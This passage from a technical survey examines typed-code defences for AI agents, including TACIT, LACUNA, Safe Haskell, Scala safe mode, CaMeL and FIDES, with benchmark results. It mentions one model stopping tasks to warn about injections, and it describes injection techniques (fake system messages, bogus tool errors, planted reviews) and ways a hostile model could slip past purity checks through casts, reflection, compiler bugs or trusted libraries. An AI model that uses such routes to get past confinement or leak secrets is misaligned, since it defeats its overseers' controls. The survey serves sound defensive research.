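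The wrapper protects the confidentiality of classified data but not its integrity. A program can wrap any text and write it over a classified file, such as the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine. A setting can forbid writes to classified paths, but they are allowed by default. The types also don't prevent a function passed to map from leaking information through its running time.

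An exception's message could contain the secret, so TACIT hides both the message and the stack trace when a function inside map fails. In the instructions for one of their experiments, Odersky and colleagues warn the model that such a failure looks like success from outside, but the user receives an empty result.

### The safety experiment

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a sample Scala project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 user tasks. Some were routine, such as listing the API endpoints in a README, and others needed the confidential material, such as summarising a classified incident report or anonymising employee reviews.

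They paired each task with 10 prompt injections, which gave 120 trials. The simpler injections were instructions in developer notes or code comments. Others used imitation system messages, invented tool errors that needed credentials to fix, claims that the secrets were synthetic test data, or ready-made Scala code to read the secret files. A further 11 trials had no injection because the user's request was itself malicious. In five of these the user asked for secrets directly, and in six the user gave a pretext, such as an emergency rotation of credentials.

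Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the Classified wrapper and once with them as plain strings. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

| | Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 injection trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
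| User tasks completed correctly | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The wrapper made a clear difference for MiniMax, which leaked in 11 trials without it. Sonnet leaked in only two, too few to distinguish from zero in a sample this size. The wrapper didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's low score without the wrapper may be an artifact of their setup, because the model often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

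For each model, zero leaks in 131 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a leak rate of up to about 2.3%. If every trial has the same independent probability p of a leak, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^131, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%. The same calculation for the 11 malicious requests alone gives an upper bound of about 24%. Both bounds assume independent trials, but the trials reused the same tasks and injections. An attacker who knows the system also would not choose attacks at random from this set.

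The type system supports the stronger claim, which covers every program the compiler accepts. Secrets enter the program only inside the wrapper. Agent code can compute on them only through pure functions, and every route to the model, such as printing, requires a capability that a pure function cannot hold. So no accepted program can send a secret to the model by an ordinary operation, even if the program was written to leak it.

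This argument holds only if the operator has marked every path that contains secrets, the library requires a capability for every operation that could carry data out, and the service behind chat is trustworthy. According to Glama, the default patterns for secret paths cover names such as .ssh, .env and .aws, so a token in a file they don't match would arrive as a plain string.

The compiler must also implement the rules correctly. Machine-checked proofs show that the type system underlying capture checking is sound, but Odersky and colleagues write that a further argument would be needed to show that safe mode has the properties they rely on. The early README describes a validator that searched submitted code for forbidden patterns while safe mode was still under development. In the later version, safe mode is on by default and works alongside that validator.

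### AgentDojo and the hotel review

The same researchers adapted the banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel domains of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads during a task. In about 1,900 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, one attack succeeded.

In that trial the user asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted, but it quoted the reviews in its answer. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the answer contained the second hotel's name. Odersky and colleagues argue that this isn't a hole in the type system, since their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That seems right, though the user still read the attacker's advertisement, because the policy protects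 secrets and doesn't check whether text from strangers is reliable.

The low number of successful attacks may owe less to pure functions than to the Classified wrapper, a simpler part of the design. In these domains, the functions that read emails, files, messages and reviews return their text in this wrapper, so the agent's main model never receives the injected instructions. It can use a second model to extract or summarise something, and then show the answer to the user. Purity probably did little to restrict sending money or email, because the published signatures for those actions mention no capability and the instructions to the model allow for side effects inside map.

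With TACIT, the agents completed between 40% and 69% of user tasks, depending on the model and domain. Odersky and colleagues describe this as comparable to CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while the program runs. That is true for banking tasks, but in office tasks with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% and CaMeL 81.4%. The comparison doesn't include agents without any defence, so it doesn't measure how much TACIT reduced task completion.

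### Permissions from the variables in scope

In TACIT a program asks for its capabilities by calling library functions. *LACUNA*, from the same group, puts the model's code inside a larger program and lets the surrounding code determine what it can use. The developer leaves a hole in the program by calling a function named agent:

```
def writeReport(text: String, out: FileEntry^): Unit =
  agent[Unit]("total the sales in text and write a summary to out")
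```

When execution reaches the call, the runtime sends the model the task, the expected result type, the surrounding source code, and the names and types of the variables available at that point. The model returns Scala code, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it in the same place. The code runs if it passes; otherwise, the model receives the errors and can try again, up to a limit.

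With capture checking turned on, the variables in scope determine what the generated code is allowed to do. Here it can use text and out. If no network capability is in scope, code that tries to open a connection doesn't compile, even if an instruction injected into the CSV text has taken over the model. The developer can give one hole a file handle and the next hole none, so permissions can change during the job. The developer also chooses the directory, because the developer's code creates out before the model writes anything.

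The generated code cannot keep a capability for later. In one of the paper's examples, a block receives an input/output object and requests a function that reads files from the model. The model writes a function that captures the object, and the compiler rejects it because the object would outlive its block. Requesting a file's contents works because the result is a plain string.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of generated code as a whole. Suppose a variable `balance` holds 100, and the model writes code that subtracts 50 from it and then returns a string where the program expects an integer. In *LACUNA*, the type error stops the code from starting, so `balance` is still 100, whereas in Python the subtraction would happen before the error appeared.

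Generated code can contain further calls to agent, each with its own expected type and its own view of the variables in scope. These nested calls make the Classified wrapper more flexible. A function passed to map normally must be fully written before anyone sees the data, but it can call a trusted local model, which reads the confidential text and then writes the code to process it. The compiler applies the same purity rule to that code.

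Code can bypass the scope by using reflection to look up functions by name at run time, or by starting an external process without holding a capability for it. *LACUNA* recommends safe mode to prevent both, and advises treating the generated code as ordinary untrusted code if safe mode is off. The types also don't limit running time or how deeply calls to `agent` can nest, so the runtime needs separate caps on both.

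The evaluation first tested the compiler alone, using roughly 400 cases that each combined host code with a snippet the compiler should accept or reject. The compiler gave the intended result in every case. This shows that the implementation handles the cases its developers thought of, but the tests didn't search for other programs that the compiler wrongly accepts.

On the four AgentDojo domains, eight attacks succeeded in 1,898 trials, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single successful attack against TACIT came from the same benchmark and models. *LACUNA* completed somewhat more user tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and domain. *LACUNA* doesn't analyse the eight attacks individually, but they are consistent with a general limit it describes, which is that if a task legitimately needs a capability, an attacker who influences the model can misuse it. For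 example, a travel agent with permission to send email can send the wrong email. The compiler enforces the scope the developer chose, but it can't detect when that scope is larger than the task needs.

### The cost in completed tasks

Both systems require the model to write typed Scala, a language with far less training material than Python. The researchers measured the effect on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer, by comparing ordinary tool calls with typed code for each model. The following figures are for the two domains that both papers cover.

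| System and model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, typed code | Retail, tool calls | Retail, typed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| *LACUNA*, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| *LACUNA*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 38.0% | 52.6% | 43.9% |

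With TACIT, every score rose slightly. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the typed interface, because the tools return structured values and the compiler explains mistakes. However, the test is better evidence about typed code than about confinement. The published signatures for the two domains include no capabilities, so the models rarely had to work within tight permissions.

SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems from GitHub, comes closer to that. MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of the problems when it had to reach files and shell commands through TACIT's capabilities, and 43.3% with its normal tools, a difference of five problems. The researchers think expressing shell work through the capability library was less natural for the model.

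*LACUNA* reports a larger drop in success rate. Across all four domains, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0% when it used ordinary tool calls. The gap is 14 percentage points, or about 55 tasks, although the paper describes the result as on par. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 33.2% to 29.1%. Each task ran only once, whereas the TACIT figures average ten runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as DeepSeek's.

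Compilation errors explain part of the difference between the systems. In the TACIT tests, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, usually only one or two. Most of the recurring errors had little to do with security, such as forgetting that a value might be null or writing a dollar sign in a string where Scala expects a variable name to follow it. In *LACUNA*, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for retail tasks, and a task took 7.1 retries on average.

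But rejections can't be the whole explanation, because the compiler rejected only 3.2% of Gemini's retail code and Gemini still solved 8.7 percentage points fewer tasks there. A more likely cause is the amount of work that *LACUNA* moves into generated code. A TACIT agent converses as usual and submits a snippet when it needs to act. In *LACUNA*, each customer message starts a new piece of typed code that must handle earlier turns, tool results and company policy together.

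The paper also reports results on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The best model answered 27.1% of 830 questions correctly. The compiler rejected 8.6% of its code, and each question needed 0.7 retries on average. *LACUNA* concludes that type checking did not reduce accuracy, but the experiment had no version without type checking, so it can't support that conclusion.

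The compiler's checking time matters less than the model's accuracy. Odersky and colleagues report that the compiler checks a typical snippet in under a second once it has warmed up, so most of the time in a retry is spent asking the model again. Retries should become less frequent as models write better Scala.

### Who writes the typed interface

Somebody has to describe each tool in types before an agent can use it. The reusable part of TACIT, which includes the capability library, the Classified wrapper and the link to the trusted model, is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and its developers need to understand capture checking. The interfaces for the airline and retail domains took a few hundred lines each, mostly data types and function signatures, and are about as long as the JSON descriptions they replaced. Models can draft such interfaces from existing tool descriptions, and Odersky and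 colleagues expect people to review the drafts before an agent runs.

Adding a new kind of resource takes more thought. In lampepfl's example of database access, the developer defines a capability type for a database connection, writes a function that grants it for the length of a block, and makes every query require it. If the type doesn't extend the right base class, the compiler won't track it, and a program could carry the connection out of the block. The developer must also add the underlying Java database library to the validator's forbidden patterns, because agent code could otherwise call that library directly without the capability.

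## What does a compile-time purity check prove, and what undermines the proof?

TACIT's Classified wrapper protects a secret only if every function the compiler accepts as pure really is pure. But languages define "pure" differently, so the check may prove less than the user assumes. Most languages also have features that can let an impure function pass the check.

### Three properties called purity

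A function can be free of outside effects, meaning that running it changes no file, sends no message and starts no process. It can also be guaranteed to return the same output for the same input, or guaranteed to finish. None of these properties implies the others. A function that posts sales figures to a server and then returns 4 always gives the same output, but it has an outside effect. A function that returns the current time has no outside effects, but its output varies. A function that only calls itself forever has no outside effects either, but it never finishes.

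The first two properties limit where summarise can send data and what data it can use. If it has no outside effects, it can't send the sales text anywhere. If its output depends only on the text it receives, it can't copy a private key from ~/.ssh into the report.

Some definitions of purity restrict only what a method changes. Sălcianu and Rinard's *Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs* defines a method as pure if it changes no memory location that existed before the call. Such a method may still read a variable that other code changes, so its output can differ from one call to the next.

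Haskell, a language built around pure functions, is stricter. A computation with outside effects has IO in its type, and an ordinary function doesn't. In *Safe Haskell*, Terei, Mazières and colleagues (2012) want ordinary functions to be deterministic and have no side effects, but they allow a function to loop forever or raise an exception. Their example of a violation is a function f that secretly reads the clock and adds the time to its argument. The expression `let x = f 3 in x + x` reads the clock once, so the result is always even. The expression `f 3 + f 3` reads it twice, so the result may be odd. The hidden clock therefore breaks referential transparency, the property that programmers and compilers rely on when they assume they can replace either expression with the other.

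Koka's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Why use an effect system?*, calls a function "pure" when it has both the exn effect (it can throw exceptions) and the div effect (it might not terminate), because that matches Haskell's notion of purity. Koka's term for a function with no effects is "total".

The difference matters for the sales report. Here are three Haskell functions that take a list of amounts and return a single amount:

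```
total, short, stuck :: [Int] -> Int

total rows = sum rows             -- adds up every row
short rows = sum (drop 1 rows)    -- leaves out the first row
stuck rows = stuck rows           -- never returns
```

Haskell's type checker accepts all of these functions as pure, while Koka's would flag only the last. Diehl's *Exotic Programming Ideas, Part 3 (Effect Systems)* shows that Koka automatically adds `div`, the effect for possible nontermination, to a function that calls itself without end. Like any sound checker, Koka's is conservative and also adds `div` to some functions that do finish. Neither language rejects `short`, because the type `[Int] -> Int` doesn't specify which rows to add. Even a total function may need years to finish, so the user needs a limit on running time in both languages.

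### Purity from an effect set or from a lack of capabilities

A compiler can prove a function pure by inferring its effect set and checking that the set is empty. The proof relies on the labels that library authors put on primitive operations. Joe-E, a subset of Java, allows a proof without effect labels.

*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) presents an object-capability language for writing programs whose security properties a reviewer can check, and for running untrusted code. *Verifiable Functional Purity in Java* (Finifter, Mettler, Sastry and Wagner, 2008) uses the object-capability model to prove that methods are deterministic and free of side effects.

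Suppose summarise is a Joe-E method that takes a String and returns a String. To affect anything outside itself, it needs a reference to an object that represents that thing, such as a file or a shared list. It could get one from an argument, from a global variable or by creating a new object. But its argument is an immutable string, and Joe-E has no mutable global variables. If the method creates a list, no other code can see it until the method returns. The method also can't create an object that opens a file, because Joe-E restricts which Java library methods a program may call. Joe-E keeps these restrictions in a "taming database".

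The method therefore has no way to cause side effects. Its argument is its only source of information, so the same text always produces the same summary, although the method may still loop forever.

A user can recognise such a method from its signature alone. In 2008, the D language required more annotation. According to Finifter and colleagues, quoted in *Purity in Java & D* (bearophile, 2010), the programmer marked a function as pure, and the function could then take only immutable arguments, read only immutable global state and call only other pure functions. By contrast, a pure Joe-E method can call methods that modify an object, as long as it created that object.

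Finifter and colleagues rewrote an AES encryption library, an experimental voting machine and an HTML parser in Joe-E, and verified that their main methods were pure. Purity makes a simple test of encryption more useful. A program can encrypt a message, decrypt the result immediately and check that it matches the original. Because a pure decryption method is deterministic, the same ciphertext and key will still give that message later. Purity doesn't show that the cipher is secure.

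These case studies show that the method works on realistic programs after someone has rewritten them. Terei and colleagues thought existing Java code was hard to move to Joe-E, because Joe-E assumes that all code is in its subset of Java and doesn't easily support mixing it with other Java code.

### Safe Haskell

Any purity check fails if the language lets code bypass its types. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` function takes a computation with outside effects and gives it the type of an ordinary value. A program could use it to open a connection inside a function of type `String -> String`.

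Library authors use such features for good reasons. The Data.ByteString library stores text in packed byte arrays and reads them directly from memory, which is fast, but the functions it offers to other code behave as pure functions. A rule that banned unsafe features everywhere would also ban this library. Safe Haskell, which has shipped with the compiler GHC since version 7.2, instead puts each module, usually one source file, into one of three classes:

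| Class | Who vouches for the module | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The compiler | Only the safe subset, and imports of trusted modules |
| Trustworthy | Its author | Anything, if other code can't misuse what it exports |
| Unsafe | Nobody | Anything, but Safe modules can't import it |

If a module has no label, GHC determines whether it qualifies as Safe. It never infers Trustworthy, because that label is a person's claim.

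Safe Haskell makes types reliable, but doesn't restrict what an IO computation does. Terei and colleagues point out that a program in the safe subset can still delete all the user's files. The person who runs the code must therefore also demand a particular type. For summarise that would be String -> String. For code that needs files, they suggest a restricted version of IO:

```
module RIO (RIO, runRIO, rioReadFile, rioWriteFile) where

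newtype RIO a = UnsafeRIO { runRIO :: IO a }
```

The two file functions check each path against a policy before they act. The constructor UnsafeRIO turns any IO computation into an RIO computation, but the module doesn't export it, so other modules can't use it. If the sales program must have the type RIO, the only outside actions it can take are reading and writing approved paths. Terei and colleagues used the same technique for a website that ran Haskell code from strangers. The site's six-line policy allowed the submitted code no input or output.

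They also measured how much existing code fitted the safe subset. GHC inferred 27.21% of over 14,000 modules on Hackage, the public Haskell library archive, to be Safe. When they kept the restrictions on language features but allowed any import, 82.66% of packages compiled. One figure counts modules and the other packages, but the gap suggests that imports of unsafe modules disqualified much more code than unsafe features did.

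In base, the standard library package, 66% of the modules needed to be marked Trustworthy, while 26% qualified as Safe. So even a program that GHC has fully checked relies heavily on code that only people have vouched for. The figures are from 2012 and describe code that people wrote without these restrictions in mind. A model can write new code to fit the subset, so for model-written programs the figures mainly indicate which libraries they can import.

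Safe Haskell did not spread as its designers hoped. In *Safe Haskell?*, a message to a Haskell mailing list, Richard Eisenberg (2021) considered removing it because GHC contained hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate code to support it. Four days later, Eisenberg wrote that it instead needed renovation as part of a larger security overhaul. In *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, a forum discussion from December 2022, several participants favoured removal. One of them objected that it does not protect against untrusted code, since a "safe" function can loop forever or use up the machine's memory. Another replied that a pure value from a student's exercise, run with a time limit, seemed safe enough. A further participant noted that most Haskell programmers never run untrusted code. They therefore have little reason to maintain the labels.

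GHC's developers have kept the feature. The compiler's user guide still documents it, and in May 2026 Wolfgang Jeltsch submitted *Turn `Trustworthy` into `Safe` in `base` where possible*, a change that reduces the number of standard modules that users must trust without verification.

### Scala's safe mode

Scala's designers faced the same problem with capture checking. A type cast, for example, can give a function that holds a network connection the type of a pure function. Safe mode imposes six restrictions, which Scala's documentation explains as follows:

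| Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|
| No unchecked type casts or pattern matches | They could drop a held capability from a type |
| No features from the `caps.unsafe` module | They could do the same |
| No `@unchecked` annotations or variants of them | They could do the same |
| No run-time reflection | It could do the same |
| Capture checking on, with all changes to data tracked | A pure function must hold no capability that its type omits |
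| Global objects only if their own code is safe | A library call could otherwise have an effect that no type records |

As in Haskell, some useful libraries need unsafe features. A programmer can mark such a library with the annotation `@assumeSafe`, which corresponds to Haskell's Trustworthy. One of the documentation's examples is a cache that stores a function's earlier results in a variable that the compiler doesn't track. This is harmless if the variable holds only those results and the function is referentially transparent, but the programmer has to verify both conditions. Another example is a trusted mail object that asks the user to confirm each message before sending it, so its protection depends on how carefully the user checks the messages.

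A program in safe mode can't use `@assumeSafe`, according to a blog post by VirtusLab, a software company. This prevents a model from marking its own code as trusted, so only the people who supply the libraries can grant that trust. At the time of the post, safe mode was available only in nightly builds of the compiler.

### Casts and reflection

An unchecked cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. Casts and reflection can both let a function do things that its type does not record. The remedy is to remove these features from the permitted language subset, but the user then has to trust that the list of removed features is complete.

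The Haskell feature Generalised Newtype Deriving can bypass restrictions that a module enforces by hiding its internals. It lets a programmer wrap an existing type in a new one and reuse the existing type's operations. Terei and colleagues used it to break a module whose lists were supposed to accept only numbers above a minimum. Without access to the module's internals, they produced a list with a minimum of 1 that contained −5 and 0. The same weakness would threaten RIO, which relies on a hidden constructor.

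Safe Haskell therefore bans the feature, and the ban accounted for about half of the packages that failed to compile in the test of language restrictions. Terei and colleagues expected to lift the ban later, but the *Safe Haskell* chapter of GHC's current user guide still includes it. A related feature, DerivingVia, stayed available in the safe subset until May 2021, according to the post that opened the 2022 discussion. The post attributes this to a design in which developers must remember to forbid each dangerous feature. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for denying access by default applies here too, because a list of permitted features would have excluded DerivingVia until somebody approved it.

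### Code in other languages

Haskell programs can call functions written in C. The programmer declares each function's type, and GHC can't check the declaration because it doesn't analyse the C code. A pure type is correct for a mathematical function such as sin, but giving one to a C function that opens a connection would hide the effect.

Safe Haskell requires every function imported from another language to have IO in its type, even a mathematical function like sin. Joe-E forbids Java's equivalent, native methods. *Per-Package Compile Time Sandboxing*, a proposal on the Mojo programming language's forum, would treat anything the compiler can't analyse as having every effect, including foreign functions, embedded machine instructions and calls that start other programs. A function that starts git would therefore count as using both files and the network.

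The rule needs an exception, because standard libraries call the operating system through foreign functions. The Mojo proposal would let only the standard library declare narrower effects for these calls. The user must trust those declarations and the foreign code behind them.

Direct access to memory causes a similar problem within the language. The Mojo proposal notes that a write through a pointer could have any effect, depending on what the pointer refers to. The proposal's best solution so far is to treat every such write as potentially having every effect, but then most functions could never count as free of effects. A commenter in the same discussion said that almost any sandbox would also have to ban embedded machine instructions, which the commenter considered bad for cryptography libraries.

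### Libraries that people wrongly trust

Suppose a library author marks a text-formatting module Trustworthy, but one of its functions lets callers run arbitrary IO under a pure type. The model's program can import the module, call that function and still pass every check on its own code.

GHC's `-fpackage-trust` option is a partial remedy. With it on, a Trustworthy module counts as trusted only if the person compiling the code has also declared trust in its package. That person can withdraw the declaration if someone finds a vulnerability. The option is off by default because, in the first version, people with no interest in Safe Haskell couldn't compile packages that used it. Without the option, GHC accepts any module's claim to be Trustworthy. A model that supplies several modules could label one of them Trustworthy, so GHC's guide recommends turning the option on for untrusted code. It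 also advises specifying the safe subset on the command line, which overrides any label in the source.

One participant in the 2022 forum discussion complained that authors applied Trustworthy to all kinds of unsafe code. That is an opinion, not a measurement, but nothing in the system prevents authors from doing this. The user still has to trust whoever wrote the declared packages, and somebody has to review the code.

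A module can also be correctly labeled Safe and still let untrusted code escape its restrictions. An internal module of the RIO system might export a function that turns any IO computation into an RIO computation. That function breaks no typing rule, so GHC would infer that the module is Safe, and the model's program could import it and escape the path policy. To prevent this, the system's author has to mark the module Unsafe by hand. Scala has a similar gap because the capabilities that the host passes to untrusted code as parameters may come from any module, safe or not. The interface's designer must make sure that the capabilities' methods expose only what the code should be able to do.

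### Bugs in the compiler

A compiler may accept a program that its own rules should reject. The fault in Generalised Newtype Deriving was one such bug, recorded in GHC's bug tracker in 2007, five years before the Safe Haskell paper. The release notes for GHC 9.14.1 list a fix for another long-standing bug, which could produce invalid coercions. A coercion is GHC's internal evidence that one type can stand in for another, so an invalid one could in principle have the same effect as an unchecked cast.

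A compiler may also check a program correctly and then translate it into the wrong machine code. *GHC 9.12.4 is now available* (wz1000, 2026) announced a fix for a critical error that made division of small integer types give wrong results. The release also fixed faults in how the compiler moved values between the processor's registers and memory, which could corrupt data. Such faults could make a sales program calculate a wrong average even though its source is pure and correct.

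Terei and colleagues don't formally guarantee that they have closed every loophole, but they want GHC's developers to treat any bug that breaks Safe Haskell's guarantees as a security bug, and users can install fixes promptly. Compiler bugs matter more when the code's author is hostile, because a hostile model that can resubmit rejected programs could search for a bug that an honest programmer would hit only by accident.

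### Code that runs during compilation

A purity check describes what a program does after compilation, but compiling it can also run code. Template Haskell, Haskell's macro system, runs parts of the source while GHC compiles the rest, and those parts can perform input and output. Preprocessors can read files, start other programs, and change the source before the type checker receives it. Many packages also have build scripts, which need file access. If a model supplies a build script with the sales program, the user may run the script before the compiler has checked anything.

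Safe Haskell forbids Template Haskell, but doesn't otherwise protect the machine that compiles the code. Terei and colleagues believe compiling with GHC would be safe if the user disabled all macros, annotations that execute code, and preprocessors, but that build scripts would be difficult to make safe without an operating-system sandbox. GHC's guide recommends compiling unreviewed code in a container or as a user with very limited access. The user then has to trust that sandbox and the kernel as well as the compiler. A simpler precaution for the sales program is to accept only source text from the model and compile it with the user's own build settings.

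The Mojo proposal leaves open how to treat compile-time code. It tentatively suggests inferring the same effects for compile-time code as for runtime code, which would let the compiler reject a macro that opens a connection.

Untrusted source code can also stall the compiler, since type inference can take exponential time in the length of the program. Terei and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because a time limit on compilation stops it and a program that hasn't finished compiling can't run.

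## What can leak from code that performs no forbidden effect?

If sales.csv has a column of customer names, the sales program can copy every name into the report without breaking its policy, because an effect set doesn't record which data a program writes.

Effect control determines which operations a program may perform. A user who plans to publish the report also needs information-flow control, which determines whether particular data may influence a particular output.

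### Two runs that must look the same

Take two versions of sales.csv with the same amounts but different customer names, and run the program once on each. If a person who sees only the report can't tell which version the program read, the names had no influence on it. The program satisfies noninterference if this is true of every such pair:

```
report(amounts, names1) = report(amounts, names2)
for all amounts, names1 and names2
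```

A program that adds up the amounts passes. A program that prints the biggest customer's name fails, and so does one that lists the amounts in alphabetical order of customer, even though its report contains no names. A single pair of runs can prove that a program fails, but there are far too many pairs to prove by testing that it passes.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) apply this definition to agents in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They compare the probabilities of the visible outcomes, because a program that calls a language model may give different answers to the same input. The definition also covers integrity, meaning protection from untrusted influence. If the two files differ only in the comments an attacker could have written, the parts of the result that the user relies on should be the same.

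### Labels on data

A system can enforce such a rule by labelling each value and working out each result's label from the labels of its inputs. A value computed from secret and public inputs is secret, and one computed from trusted and untrusted inputs is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list who may read a value. If Ann and Ben may read the sales file, and Ben and Cara may read a price list, only Ben may read a report that combines them. The system compares the label with the destination before any data leaves.

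Copied data is fairly easy to track, but leaks that involve no copying are harder to catch. For example, a program might write "A" if a certain customer appears in the file and "B" if not, which reveals whether the customer is there. To catch this kind of leak, called an implicit flow, the system must also label whatever the program does inside a branch that depends on a secret.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent's work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other has no tools and extracts information from untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. In CaMeL, these records are called capabilities, but they work as labels, which the interpreter checks before the plan calls a tool.

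The planning model never reads the untrusted text, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step to the plan. The text can still influence a step's arguments or the value that decides between two branches, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this second kind of influence "branch steering" and accepts that its system allows it.

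Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL loses labels when a program skips a branch. Suppose a public variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only inside a branch that depends on a secret. CaMeL marks the variable secret if the branch runs. Otherwise the variable stays public, although its value now reveals that the program skipped the branch. Their interpreter stops a program that tries to change public state inside a secret branch. They also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a string literal.

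They then reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent they built on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs.

| Tasks completed without an attack | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, label checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, but the checks clearly prevented CaMeL from completing many tasks. Their benefit is harder to see in this benchmark. Of the attacked runs that finished, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain, so separating the two models was generally enough to stop it.

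### FIDES

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels messages, individual fields in tool results, and variables, and checks the labels before each tool call. If a result would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. If the model reads the contents itself, the whole conversation takes on the variable's label, and FIDES restricts later tool calls more tightly.

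FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It tracks data that the agent copies, but not what the agent's choice of action reveals. If an agent sends a message only when a certain customer is in the file, sending it reveals that the customer is there, whatever the message contains. Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive because it would ban almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

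Their tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, though this count relies on the researchers' own inspection, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring gave FIDES three. The checks reduced the number of completed tasks in most domains:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
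|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. Using o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

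Microsoft now ships FIDES as an experimental Python feature of its Agent Framework. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as untrusted and public. The documentation describes this default as failing closed, which is true for prompt injection but not for secrets. If an unlabelled tool reads customer names, the framework treats them as public, so the confidentiality check won't stop them from going to a public destination.

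### Checking flows before the program runs

CaMeL and FIDES track labels while a program runs. *LLMEffect* (Sen, 2026), a student research poster, proposes checking them in the source code. LLMEffect puts security labels on data passed to a language model. It also controls the model's output with typestate, a technique in which a value's type records what the program has already done with it. The program must bring the model's answer into an approved state before using it as a database query, a shell command or a call to another service.

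The poster's abstract outlines a Python implementation but gives no measurements. A static checker can examine both branches of a conditional, so it could avoid CaMeL's problem with skipped branches. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's dynamic types, exceptions and reflection make static analysis difficult. A checker for Python would probably lose labels in code that uses these features.

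A coarser static check puts one label on the whole session. Fonseca's *AeonBox* describes an agent for the code-hosting site GitHub whose programs pass a session object from step to step. Reading a private repository marks the session's type as tainted, and the function that creates a public issue accepts only an untainted session. A program that reads a private repository and then creates a public issue therefore fails to compile, even if the issue contains nothing from the repository. *AeonBox* reports no measurements either.

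### Releasing some of the secret on purpose

If the amounts in sales.csv are secret as well as the names, the report violates noninterference because its totals depend on the amounts. Useful programs often need deliberate exceptions to this rule. Declassification marks secret data as fit for release, and endorsement marks untrusted data as fit to act on.

One way to limit the exception is to restrict the form of the data. If a program may release only one of n fixed values, it reveals at most log₂ n bits. FIDES can record this limit in the label, so that a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but refuse free text. Sorting a customer comment into one of eight categories releases at most three bits, but sorting 1,000 comments releases up to 3,000 bits, enough for 23 keys of 128 bits, so the limit has to cover all the releases together. The number of bits also doesn't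 measure harm, since the sales total for a region with only one customer reveals what that customer spent.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori with endorsement removed. The share of tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. But endorsement also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded against Randori, out of 1,296 attempted. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine payment request from a false one in a file that the user has told the agent to obey.

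A person can also approve each exception. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can do all ten without a separate approval for each. Their agent plans with access to the policy, and on AgentDojo it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. They left out declassification because the decision to release private data depends heavily on the situation, which a user can judge better for a specific action.

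### Failures, timing and budgets as signals

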